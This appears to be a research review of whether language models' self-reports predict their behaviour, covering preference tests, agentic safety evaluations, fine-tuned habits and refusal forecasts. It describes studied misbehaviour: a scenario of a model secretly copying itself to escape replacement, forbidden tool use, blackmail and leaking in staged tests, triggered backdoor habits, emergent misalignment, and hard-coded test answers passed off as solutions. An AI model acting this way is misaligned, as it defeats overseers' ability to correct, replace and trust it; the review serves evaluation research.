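If a model prefers one outcome to another, it might work harder when success would bring about the outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different numbers of people from different countries, or adopting different government policies. A ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the rest.

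The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition and said a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes. The table shows how often the first version won in this and three other comparisons, excluding ties.

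| First version | Second version | First version won | Clear effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 model-task pairs |
| Added plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | Not comparable |

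The confidence interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit was small. A plea for effort made a large difference, which shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Bigger gaps between the two outcomes in a model's ranking didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

The models' work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, which makes it less likely that they ignored the sponsor's promise as an obvious fiction. But the researchers chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the drop in quality may reflect that training more than a preference about how the world should be.

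Developers would want this lack of favouritism. A good translator doesn't translate worse when the fee goes to a cause they dislike, and can still say honestly which cause they prefer. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may similarly override their preferences. Zhou and Ackerman's result shows that an evaluator shouldn't infer effort from preference. The stated preferences may still have been true, and the models never predicted that they would try harder for one outcome than another. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, so stronger ones might behave differently.

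### From a chat answer to an agent's behaviour

Using a questionnaire to judge an agent's safety assumes that the model's answers to short descriptions will match its behaviour inside a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information, carries out its commands and stores its notes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give four reasons to doubt this, based on what changes when a model runs inside a scaffold.

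A model receives different inputs when it is asked what it would do than when it has to act. In one example, a questionnaire describes a situation in which the model works inside an AI company and has found an email saying that the company will retire it tomorrow in favour of a model with more safety training. The model is then told that it could secretly copy itself, and asked whether it will.

An agent in the same situation would see a cluttered workspace. Colleagues are arranging lunch and joking about a rival's new product, and a fire safety policy is open. A cheerful email announces that "4.78 pro ultra omni mini" arrives tomorrow and praises the team's fine-tuning. A file explains how to update the company's models. The agent would have to infer that the email is about its own replacement and that it could copy itself.

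The agent also has more options than the questionnaire's two answers. It can open files, run code and send messages in any order, and a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look harmless.

The third difference is interaction. A questionnaire usually ends after one reply, but an agent sees the result of each action and adapts, so an early mistake or discovery can change its later actions. The fourth difference is internal processing. Scaffolds often prompt a model to plan, break a task into parts and consult its memory, none of which happens when it picks an option from a short list.

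Most of the evidence that these differences matter for safety is indirect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which small changes of wording alter a model's answers, which shows that the answers are unreliable but not how an agent would behave. They also cite an experiment in which access to tools raised accuracy on one dataset to 27.3%, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools, and another in which a scaffold raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. Those results concern what models can do, and don't show that a model that declines to copy itself in a questionnaire would copy itself when given the tools.

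The most direct evidence that models behave differently in chat and as agents comes from safety tests of the same models in both settings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite two studies in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In a third study they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

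Even so, a refusal in chat is behaviour, not a prediction about what the model would do as an agent. These studies also mainly show a change in the level of harmful behaviour. If every model becomes more compliant as an agent, the models that gave the safest answers in chat could still be the safest agents. Testing that would require questionnaire answers and agentic behaviour from the same set of models. Blandfort and Pawar's airline task is closer to what is needed, because it compares a model's predictions with its own behaviour as an agent.

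Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also consider why a questionnaire might work despite the four differences. A description might trigger the same internal processing as the real situation, but models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The model might instead predict its own behaviour, but it would then have to consider the many real situations that fit a short description, including the rare ones where it would do something dangerous. These arguments give good reasons to expect questionnaires to fail, but they don't measure whether questionnaires actually do.

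The STAR results and the reading test complicate the argument, because stated preferences failed to predict behaviour in both, even without a scaffold. Slama and colleagues also found no significant difference between the reading test and the agentic tasks in how much preferences mattered, though the comparison had little statistical power. Using a model as an agent probably adds to the problem, but much of it exists even when the model has no tools.

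Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young don't rule out that a questionnaire could be valid for agents. They suggest testing one on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, in various scaffolds and situations. A questionnaire that can't identify those models has little chance of detecting a tendency to misbehave that arose by accident.

### Choices in written dilemmas

Some answers to hypothetical questions do predict results on a separate safety test. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used models' choices in 3,000 written dilemmas to rate 16 values, much as Mahajan and colleagues did. In one dilemma, the model must decide whether to report that another AI has faked medical results, when doing so would halt promising trials. The researchers then compared the ratings of 28 models with their published scores on HarmBench, which measures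 how well models resist attempts to get help with cybercrime, biological weapons and other harms.

Six of the 16 values were significantly related to the safety scores. Models whose choices favoured privacy (.51), truthfulness (.43) or respect (.40) tended to be safer. Those whose choices favoured care (−.48), learning (−.49) or sustainability (−.55) tended to be less safe. Chance would produce about one significant result in 16, although the ratings aren't independent, since a win for one value is a loss for another. Many of the models come from the same few developers, so a company's careful training may explain both the privacy-minded choices and the high safety scores.

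The values that predicted HarmBench scores in this study came from choices in dilemmas, although Blandfort and Pawar list it among studies in which stated preferences or values predict behaviour. When Chiu and colleagues asked two models directly which values mattered more, the answers didn't match those choices. The rank correlation was −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though with only 16 values neither is distinguishable from zero. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in their choices. The direct questions made the models choose between values, and Mahajan and colleagues found that forced choices can make models look more inconsistent than they are.

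The result still partly answers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, who count these dilemmas as a questionnaire. Models' choices in short written scenarios predicted their results on HarmBench, a different kind of test, well enough to help an evaluator compare models. But HarmBench tests what a model writes, so the result doesn't show that the choices would also predict what an agent does with tools.

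An evaluator who can't yet test an agent can therefore learn more from a model's choices in many concrete cases than from its ranking of its own values. Choices the model must carry out are better evidence still. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose which of two user questions to answer, and then answer it. All 20 tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. An evaluator who tested only answers to assigned questions would miss this, because a model could answer each one honestly and still, when given a choice, avoid the questions where honesty is most needed.

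## Whether models can describe habits they were trained into

Outsiders rarely know exactly which habits a deployed model learned in training, so it is hard for them to judge whether the model describes itself accurately. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a habit into a model themselves. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) on many examples of a single habit, then asked the models to describe themselves.

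In one experiment, researchers trained a model on examples of choices between a risky option and a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a large reward or a smaller guaranteed reward. The model learned to take the risk every time. The examples never described these choices as risky, and researchers later questioned the model in new conversations that didn't include them. If the model then describes itself as risk-seeking, it can't be repeating a description from its new training.

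The other habits included writing code with security flaws and playing a game called Make Me Say, in which the model steers a user into saying a chosen word without using the word or revealing its aim. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open-weight models. They asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "How secure is the code you write?" After ordinary fine-tuning, between 68% and 100% of the answers matched the trained habit.

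Models can also report finer detail than broad labels such as "risky" and "insecure". In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character weighed five features, such as ceiling height and natural light, using randomly drawn weights. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights. When asked for the weights, the models gave answers that correlated .54 (GPT-4o) and .50 (GPT-4o mini) with the weights implied by their later choices.

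The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, since a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Before fine-tuning, the same models gave answers that correlated .10 and −.01 with those weights. But the models were describing characters they had been told to play, so these are self-reports only in a loose sense.

### Habits that need a trigger

Some habits appear only when the prompt contains a particular word or topic. A self-report would be especially valuable for these habits, because ordinary tests will usually miss the trigger. The model could report that it has such a habit, and might also be able to name the trigger.

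Models have trouble reporting habits that depend on a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks when a trigger was present and avoid them otherwise, then tested whether the models would report this. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the test on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model. It learned to respond to the trigger almost perfectly, but it was much worse at reporting the habit than Betley and colleagues' models, and worse even than the original Gemma model.

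Getting a model to name the trigger is even harder. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute Betley and colleagues' failures to do this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns that a trigger leads to bad behaviour doesn't also learn that the behaviour comes from the trigger. Adding reversed examples to the training data helped larger models such as GPT-4o. When Shen and colleagues tried this on two small models, the overlap between the real trigger and the best of 200 guesses rose only from 0 to .02 and .042, on a scale where 1 is an exact match.

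A model may retain information about a trained habit even when it doesn't report it. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained seven hidden habits into versions of Qwen3-14B. Three of these, including adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, led to broader bad behaviour. Without intervention, the models with those three habits never reported what they had learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński suspect that stock phrases such as "I am helpful and harmless" displace the report, so they trained an add-on that maintains the internal activity associated with the habit while the model describes itself.

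With the add-on, every model produced some correct reports. One model learned to answer in French after a marker. With the add-on, it reported this habit correctly on at most 8% of questions before it had learned the habit, and on more than half afterwards. The training data was the same throughout, so the timing suggests that the reports reflect what the model has learned. But an auditor needs the training data to build the add-on, so these reports are very different from a model volunteering the information.

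### Models made harmful by narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves reflect this change. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 false answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

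At each stage, the researchers gave the model each of 320 provocative prompts ten times, and a judge model scored the most harmful reply. They also had the model rate itself in four ways on six scales, such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. In one of the four, it had to answer an unrelated question in French if it was harmless and in German if it was harmful. In the table, 0 is harmless or aligned and 1 is harmful or misaligned. Each cell gives the scores before training, after the harmful training and after the corrective training.

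| Harmful training | Model | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trivia | GPT-4.1 | .07, .80, .18 | .01, .69, .06 |
| False trivia | GPT-4.1 mini | .08, .60, .52 | .02, .67, .26 |
| False trivia | GPT-4.1 nano | .07, .73, .60 | .09, .65, .14 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | .07, .41, .17 | .01, .51, .14 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 mini | .08, .56, .32 | .02, .28, .29 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 nano | .07, .21, .23 | .09, .35, .23 |

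All six models rated themselves worse after the harmful training. In the two full-sized models, harmfulness and self-rating rose together and then fell most of the way back. The two measures had a rank correlation of .79 across all 15 versions. Some of that correlation comes from the three original models, which scored low on both. Without them, the averages in the table give a correlation of about .67.

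The smaller models often stayed harmful after their self-ratings had recovered. Corrective training brought the nano trivia model's self-rating down to .14, close to its original .09, but its harmfulness fell only to .60. The full-sized code model also rated itself .14 after correction, but its harmfulness was .17, so an evaluator who saw only the self-ratings couldn't have told the two models apart.

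Part of this gap may arise because the researchers counted the worst of ten replies, while the self-ratings concern the model's general character. A self-rating of "mostly harmless" could be fair for a model that gives one vile answer in ten, but developers still need to know about that answer.

The trivia models may also have rated themselves badly because they were trained to answer short questions wrongly. A model that used to call itself honest would then answer "dishonest". The code models are better evidence because their training didn't have this side effect, and the full-sized model's self-rating still moved from .01 to .51. However, the code models' self-ratings didn't match how harmful each one was. GPT-4.1 mini was the most harmful of the three but rated itself the least misaligned.

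Other models' self-descriptions don't reflect insecure code training so readily. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad answers, then asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, even though at least one in ten of their replies was harmful on 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions, respectively.

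On the graded scales that Vaugrante and colleagues used, the same three models rated themselves worse than the original Qwen, at .28 to .41 compared with .04. The ratings therefore showed a change that did not appear in the choice between two descriptions. A jump in self-rating after fine-tuning is a good reason to test a model for harm, but a model whose rating stays normal still needs testing.

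### How small a change is enough

Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would give a model both a habit and the ability to describe it accurately. They used adapters, which leave a model's original weights unchanged and add a correction to a layer's output. If a layer turns an input x into Wx, the adapter makes it Wx + cBAx, where c is a constant and A and B are small matrices learned in training. In the smallest version, called rank one, A has a single row and B a single column. Ax is then a single number, and the correction is always the vector B scaled by that number, so the adapter can push the model's internal activity along only one direction.

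Researchers used a rank-one adapter in a single layer to install a habit in the models. In a further test, they replaced the adapter with one fixed vector added to the layer's activations. The table shows how often the models' self-descriptions matched the installed habit.

| Habit | Larger adapter in every layer | Rank-one adapter in one layer | One fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
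| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Steering the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Steering the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The researchers trained the adapters and these vectors on examples of the habit that included no self-descriptions. A single adapter or vector therefore seems to change both what the model does and what it writes about itself. Wang, Engels and colleagues had already found this for risky and safe choices. The ten words that their "safe" direction promoted most included "cautious", "cautions" and words for "reduce" in several languages, as well as the unrelated word "clarinet". Fine-tuning had probably pushed the model towards a general concept of caution that it had already learned.

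The effect is domain-specific. The directions for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, and removing any trace of one from the other made little difference. Adding the risk direction to a model and asking about its code produced matching answers only 18–22% of the time. Adding the insecure-code direction and asking about risk did so 10–11% of the time.

Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt a separate "self-aware persona" for each domain. But directions that install different habits should differ even if a model has one general ability to report whichever habit is present. There is some evidence for such an ability. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on hundreds of models with known habits. With the adapter, models correctly reported habits that were not in its training data, but models also reported habits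 they didn't have.

### Inspection or self-image

A model that correctly calls itself risk-seeking may have some access to its own tendencies and be reporting them. Alternatively, training on risky choices may have turned it into a risk-taking character, and such characters describe themselves as risk-taking. This second explanation, the common-cause coupling that Kocielnik and colleagues describe, doesn't require the model to inspect itself. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the two explanations.

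The failures favour the self-image explanation. Weckauff and colleagues' model gave harmful legal advice but always picked the description of an aligned AI. If its answers came from inspecting its own tendencies, they should have reflected the harmful advice. Weckauff and colleagues also found, in a preliminary analysis, that the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for harmful self-ratings were nearly at right angles, so the behaviour and the self-ratings could change independently.

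Changing how a model describes itself can also change its behaviour. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the self-reports of a harmful model could make it at least as harmful as training on the original bad examples. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on statements about what they are, even statements that mention no goals or preferences, changed their stated preferences about whether developers should modify, replace or copy them.

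The new self-image may not be coherent. Tagade and colleagues asked models that had undergone harmful training "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer.

The results of Plunkett and colleagues' experiment are the hardest to explain by a model's self-image, because no ordinary idea of a character includes a numerical weight for ceiling height. Even so, training on the choices may have taught the models to state matching weights as a side effect, without introspection.

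To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change a habit without changing the model's self-image, then check whether its self-report changes too. Vaugrante and colleagues' corrective training came close to doing this by accident. In the two smaller trivia models, the self-ratings fell sharply but the behaviour stayed harmful. In the GPT-4.1 mini code model, harmfulness fell but the self-rating barely changed. If the models were inspecting their behaviour, their self-ratings should have matched it, but they didn't in either case. The results from the full-sized models can't distinguish between the explanations, because behaviour and self-ratings recovered together. Another test is whether a second model, which can't inspect the first, could produce the same description.

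An evaluator can use a model's description of its own habit to predict its behaviour as long as the description matches the habit. The two often match immediately after the model is fine-tuned on one consistent habit. Any later training can make the description inaccurate, and an evaluator could not tell this from the description itself.

### Whether models foresee their own refusals

Developers also train habits into the models they release, such as refusing harmful requests. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested whether four models could predict their own refusals: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from safe to clearly harmful, and took the clearly harmful ones from the existing test set AdvBench. Each request also had two paraphrases. The models first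 predicted whether they would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation.

Gondil used d′ ("d prime") to measure how well models' predictions separated refusals from non-refusals, regardless of any general tendency to predict "yes" or "no". It equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it wrongly predicted it would refuse, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. For a model with no tendency towards either answer, a d′ of 2.4 means about 88% of predictions are correct, and 3.5 means about 96%.

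| Model | d′ | Correct predictions, all requests | Correct predictions, borderline requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 78–79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 66–69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 56–67% |

Llama's predictions separated the two kinds of request well, but they included far too many refusals, which lowered their accuracy. This bias is easier to fix than a low d′ because an evaluator who knows about it can correct for it.

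On borderline requests, which a model refused in some wordings and answered in others, d′ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1. With three wordings, that usually means one or two refusals, so giving the same prediction for all three could be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did no better than that, and the Claude models did only a little better. Stated confidence didn't reliably indicate which predictions were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it gave its highest confidence rating, but GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

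Easy cases account for much of the good overall scores. Anyone could guess that an assistant will answer a safe question about chemistry and refuse to help build a bomb. Gondil didn't compare the models' predictions with an outsider's, so a high d′ may reflect knowledge of what assistants in general refuse.

The models were also given the exact request. This makes prediction easier than in Blandfort and Pawar's question about pushback, which required estimating a rate over 100 imagined cases.

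### Why installed habits may be easier to report

Habits deliberately trained into a model are unusually simple. Thousands of training examples all show the same behaviour, and a common word, such as "risky", often describes the result. A deployed model's tendency to give in to users comes from a mixture of influences and varies with what the user says, so no single word or number describes it well.

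Researchers who installed a habit can ask about it directly. For example, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" includes the right answer as one of two options. An evaluator looking for unknown problems has to ask more open questions, such as whether the model does anything unusual. When Shenoy and colleagues asked Qwen3 models general questions of this kind, the models reported fewer than 10% of their installed habits without the adapter, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

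Training may also give a deployed model a ready-made description of itself that hides its ordinary tendencies. Shenoy and colleagues tested something close to this with two habits, one of which was passing off hard-coded test answers as complete solutions. The model reported the habits 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers added them after training the adapter, but 8% and 10% of the time when they were already in the starting model. However, the adapter may have learned to report whatever differs from the starting model, which would make it less likely to report habits that were already there.

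Plunkett and colleagues found a smaller difference. For characters that hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning, the models' stated weights correlated .46 and .40 with their choices, not far below the .54 and .50 for installed weights. But a model could use general knowledge to guess both which cereal a character like Jean Valjean would buy and why, so the lower figures are also weaker evidence that it knows anything about itself.

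## Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

A model may predict its own refusals correctly because it has information about itself, or only because it has learned what AI assistants usually refuse. Its accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, since an outsider who knows what assistants usually refuse could make many of the same predictions. To show self-knowledge, the model would have to predict its refusals more accurately than the outsider does.

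*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model, asked in the right way, can use internal information about itself that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. Experiments on installed habits can't by themselves settle whether this is true, because a model may describe such a habit correctly without inspecting itself.

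### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues compared how well two models predicted the behaviour of one of them. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own answers. A typical question gave the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the model's response. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". Other questions asked whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could just respond to the quoted prompt as usual.

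They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, and tested both models on kinds of task that neither had seen in training. Neither model could write out any reasoning before answering. They also reversed the experiment, with GPT-4o as the model to be predicted.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
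|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. More examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 of them. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

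Memorised facts do not easily explain two further results. First, the training examples gave only the model's most likely answer, but its predictions also came to reflect how often it would give other answers. On a task that involved continuing a list of animals, self-training cut Llama's average error about these frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. Second, Binder and colleagues changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which described a model's own behaviour. Where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

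Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would write and then giving the second letter. This would be an advantage over an outsider, because only Llama can run Llama's computation. It would also explain why the models failed when the answer was long. When asked for the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response, they did no better than guessing the most common answer. A model can't compute a whole film review internally before writing the first word of its prediction.

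The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared for sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would switch its answer after "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's response with 76.5% accuracy. Both beat the 50% baseline, so the behaviour was predictable, but Llama had no useful information about it beyond what GPT-4o had learned from examples.

Later studies of privileged access disagree. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's output would change if researchers removed part of its input or swapped part of its internal activity, and Qwen predicted the changes better than Llama did. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences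 no better than other models' judgements did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly reports that models guessed other models' sampling temperatures as well as their own.

All of these tests concern single responses. Evaluators can find the second letter of a model's answer by running the prompt, but they need help with behaviour that takes a lot of work to measure.

### Predicting where a model misbehaves

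Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts of that kind. Their models had to predict how often they would do something in each of a set of situations, which the study calls conditions. The nine evaluations covered:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up correct answers under pushback
- picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
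- using a forbidden tool under growing pressure
- breaking company policy as an airline agent
- handing the airline's customer over to a human
- lying when a system prompt encourages it
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting a person die in staged office scenarios.

The 12 entries were six small or mid-sized models, plus three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each run with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 ways of predicting the rates. Some involved asking the model about itself, some involved asking it about AI in general, and some didn't consult the model. They chose settings for each method on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the remaining part once. They used none of the office scenarios for tuning.

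In the sycophancy example, other models' behaviour predicted Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour better than its own forecasts did. Llama's flat forecast of 0% didn't indicate on which exam subjects a user could talk it out of its answers. When the researchers showed it the exact questions and the user's objections, its predictions correlated .20 with its behaviour. The average rate at which other models gave in correlated .37. Some subjects evidently make many models easier to sway, and an evaluator can learn which ones by testing any of those models.

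The same pattern held on average across the nine evaluations:

| Basis of the prediction | Question asked about | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | the model itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation | capable AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model's measured record elsewhere | the model itself | .19 |
| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | the model | .28 |
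| The exact test questions | the model itself | .24 |
| The exact test questions | capable AI agents in general | .28 |
| The exact test questions, averaged over other models | each of those models | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | no question asked | .53 |

Forecasts improved with more information, but not when the question was about the model itself. With the exact questions shown, forecasts about "you" scored .03 lower than forecasts about AI agents in general, with an interval from −.10 to +.03. Any advantage from asking about the model itself is therefore small.

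The first row partly reflects flat denials, which score zero whether the model knows nothing or won't give a graded answer. Asking the model which of two situations is more likely to lead to the behaviour avoids this, because it never has to state a rate. When the model was given only the description, this raised the correlation to .22, nearly as high as when it was shown the exact questions. An evaluator who has to rely on asking the model should therefore consider asking for comparisons.

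The .35 for other models' answers is an average over several models, so it doesn't prove that any particular model is a better judge of Llama than Llama is. Averaging cancels out individual errors, which can make a group more accurate than one respondent even if each member knows less.

A fairer test compares one model's answers with each model's behaviour. If the answers contained self-knowledge, they should best match the behaviour of the model that gave them. When the models were given the exact questions, their answers correlated .27 with their own behaviour and .25 with other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read their own and one another's measured records and predict the rest of the behaviour. The models scored .24 with their own record and .25 with another model's. So the records were useful, but the models were no better at reading their own than another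 model's.

When the models had only descriptions to work from, they mostly agreed with one another. On demographic bias, the smaller models' self-reports correlated .74 with each other and .35 with their own behaviour. The self-reports seem to reflect a shared idea of how AI assistants behave, which the models probably learned from similar text.

### Whether there was anything to know

A model can't show self-knowledge if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to the model. This share is 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average behaviour, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, if r = .6 and c = .9, the share is about 56%.

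The share was only about .04 for exam accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, and about .10 for picking the high-scoring wrong answer. It was about .76 for demographic bias and .97 for breaking airline policy. These figures are upper limits, since a model could have a stable quirk it could never report, but they still leave room for substantial self-knowledge.

On the airline policy test, other models' behaviour did not predict a model's own (correlation −.09), so an outsider lacked its usual advantage and a model with real self-knowledge could have stood out. The models' own predictions correlated only .01 with their behaviour when based on a description, and .11 when the models saw the opening of the exact task. However, each model had just seven test conditions, and the opening was a limited basis for a forecast because the episode could run for many more steps. The result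 is therefore weaker evidence against self-knowledge than the single-turn tests, where the model saw everything.

One analysis shows some sign of self-knowledge. With other models' behaviour held constant, a model's predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with its own behaviour at .12 (interval .05 to .20). Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and sycophancy. It might reflect self-knowledge, or it might reflect a good reading of the questions that caught something the other models' average missed.

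Another result suggests that a little private information could affect a model's answer without the model distinguishing it from other information. When models predicted how well another, named model would do on exam questions, their predictions fitted their own performance (.28) better than the named model's (.21). Reading a question probably starts the model working on it, and any difficulty it has then affects the forecast, whichever model the prompt names. This is close to Binder and colleagues' self-simulation. But the pattern appeared in the data used for tuning, and the self-advantage in those data on the same exam questions nearly vanished in the final test.

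### What the word "you" changes

Models do consistently give more flattering predictions when asked about "you" than when asked about capable AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when shown the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves without the questions and 2 points higher with them. A general habit of giving low numbers would not explain both results.

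The models were also too optimistic in absolute terms. Every model denied that it would use the forbidden tool, but those that ever used it did so in roughly 42% of cases. Across all nine evaluations, self-reports based on a description were 19 points too low on average, while answers to the question about AI in general were 7 points too low.

Part of the shift comes from how models interpret the question. Asking about "you" tends to produce a statement of policy, whereas asking about "a typical AI assistant" produces an estimate. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question, the share of answers of exactly 0 fell from 72% to 49%. Spelling out the misbehaviour made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would pick the high-scoring answer 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to 0% when the description made clear that this meant choosing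 a wrong answer for points.

An evaluator can't correct a self-report by adding 15 points. Models also rank the situations differently when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, so the general answer isn't just the self-report without the flattery. It isn't always more accurate, either. When shown the exact questions about lying under pressure, models overestimated their own rate by 15 points and that of AI agents in general by 28. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so the size of the shift is less certain than their planned findings.

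### Bigger models and extra training

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear difference between frontier and smaller models in how well they describe themselves, although frontier models should do better if self-knowledge comes with general ability. The comparison used the four text-only evaluations, because the frontier models misbehaved too rarely in many of the agentic ones. The frontier models' self-reports scored .02 higher, with an interval from −.12 to +.17. With the exact questions, the averages were .36 for frontier models and .32 for smaller ones, and removing "you" from the question did not lower the frontier models' scores.

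That interval is wide enough to include a useful improvement. Across all 12 entries, exam accuracy had a correlation of .48 with the accuracy of self-reports. This isn't statistically significant with so few entries, but it could reflect a real trend. The study therefore found no gain from scale, but didn't rule one out.

Developers could instead train a model on a record of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how much more often they endorse a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "Yes" than when it is "No". All four got better at this, but the training also changed their behaviour. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated .95 with its old behaviour and .85 with its new behaviour, so it was partly describing how it behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama-3.3-70B, which changed most, but the correlations they list for it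 are higher for its new behaviour (.93) than for its old behaviour (.74).

In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models trained on explanations of an earlier version's behaviour explained their own current behaviour better than the earlier version's. They also explained it better than an external explainer did. However, they were explaining particular outputs, which may be easier than stating how often they behave in a certain way.

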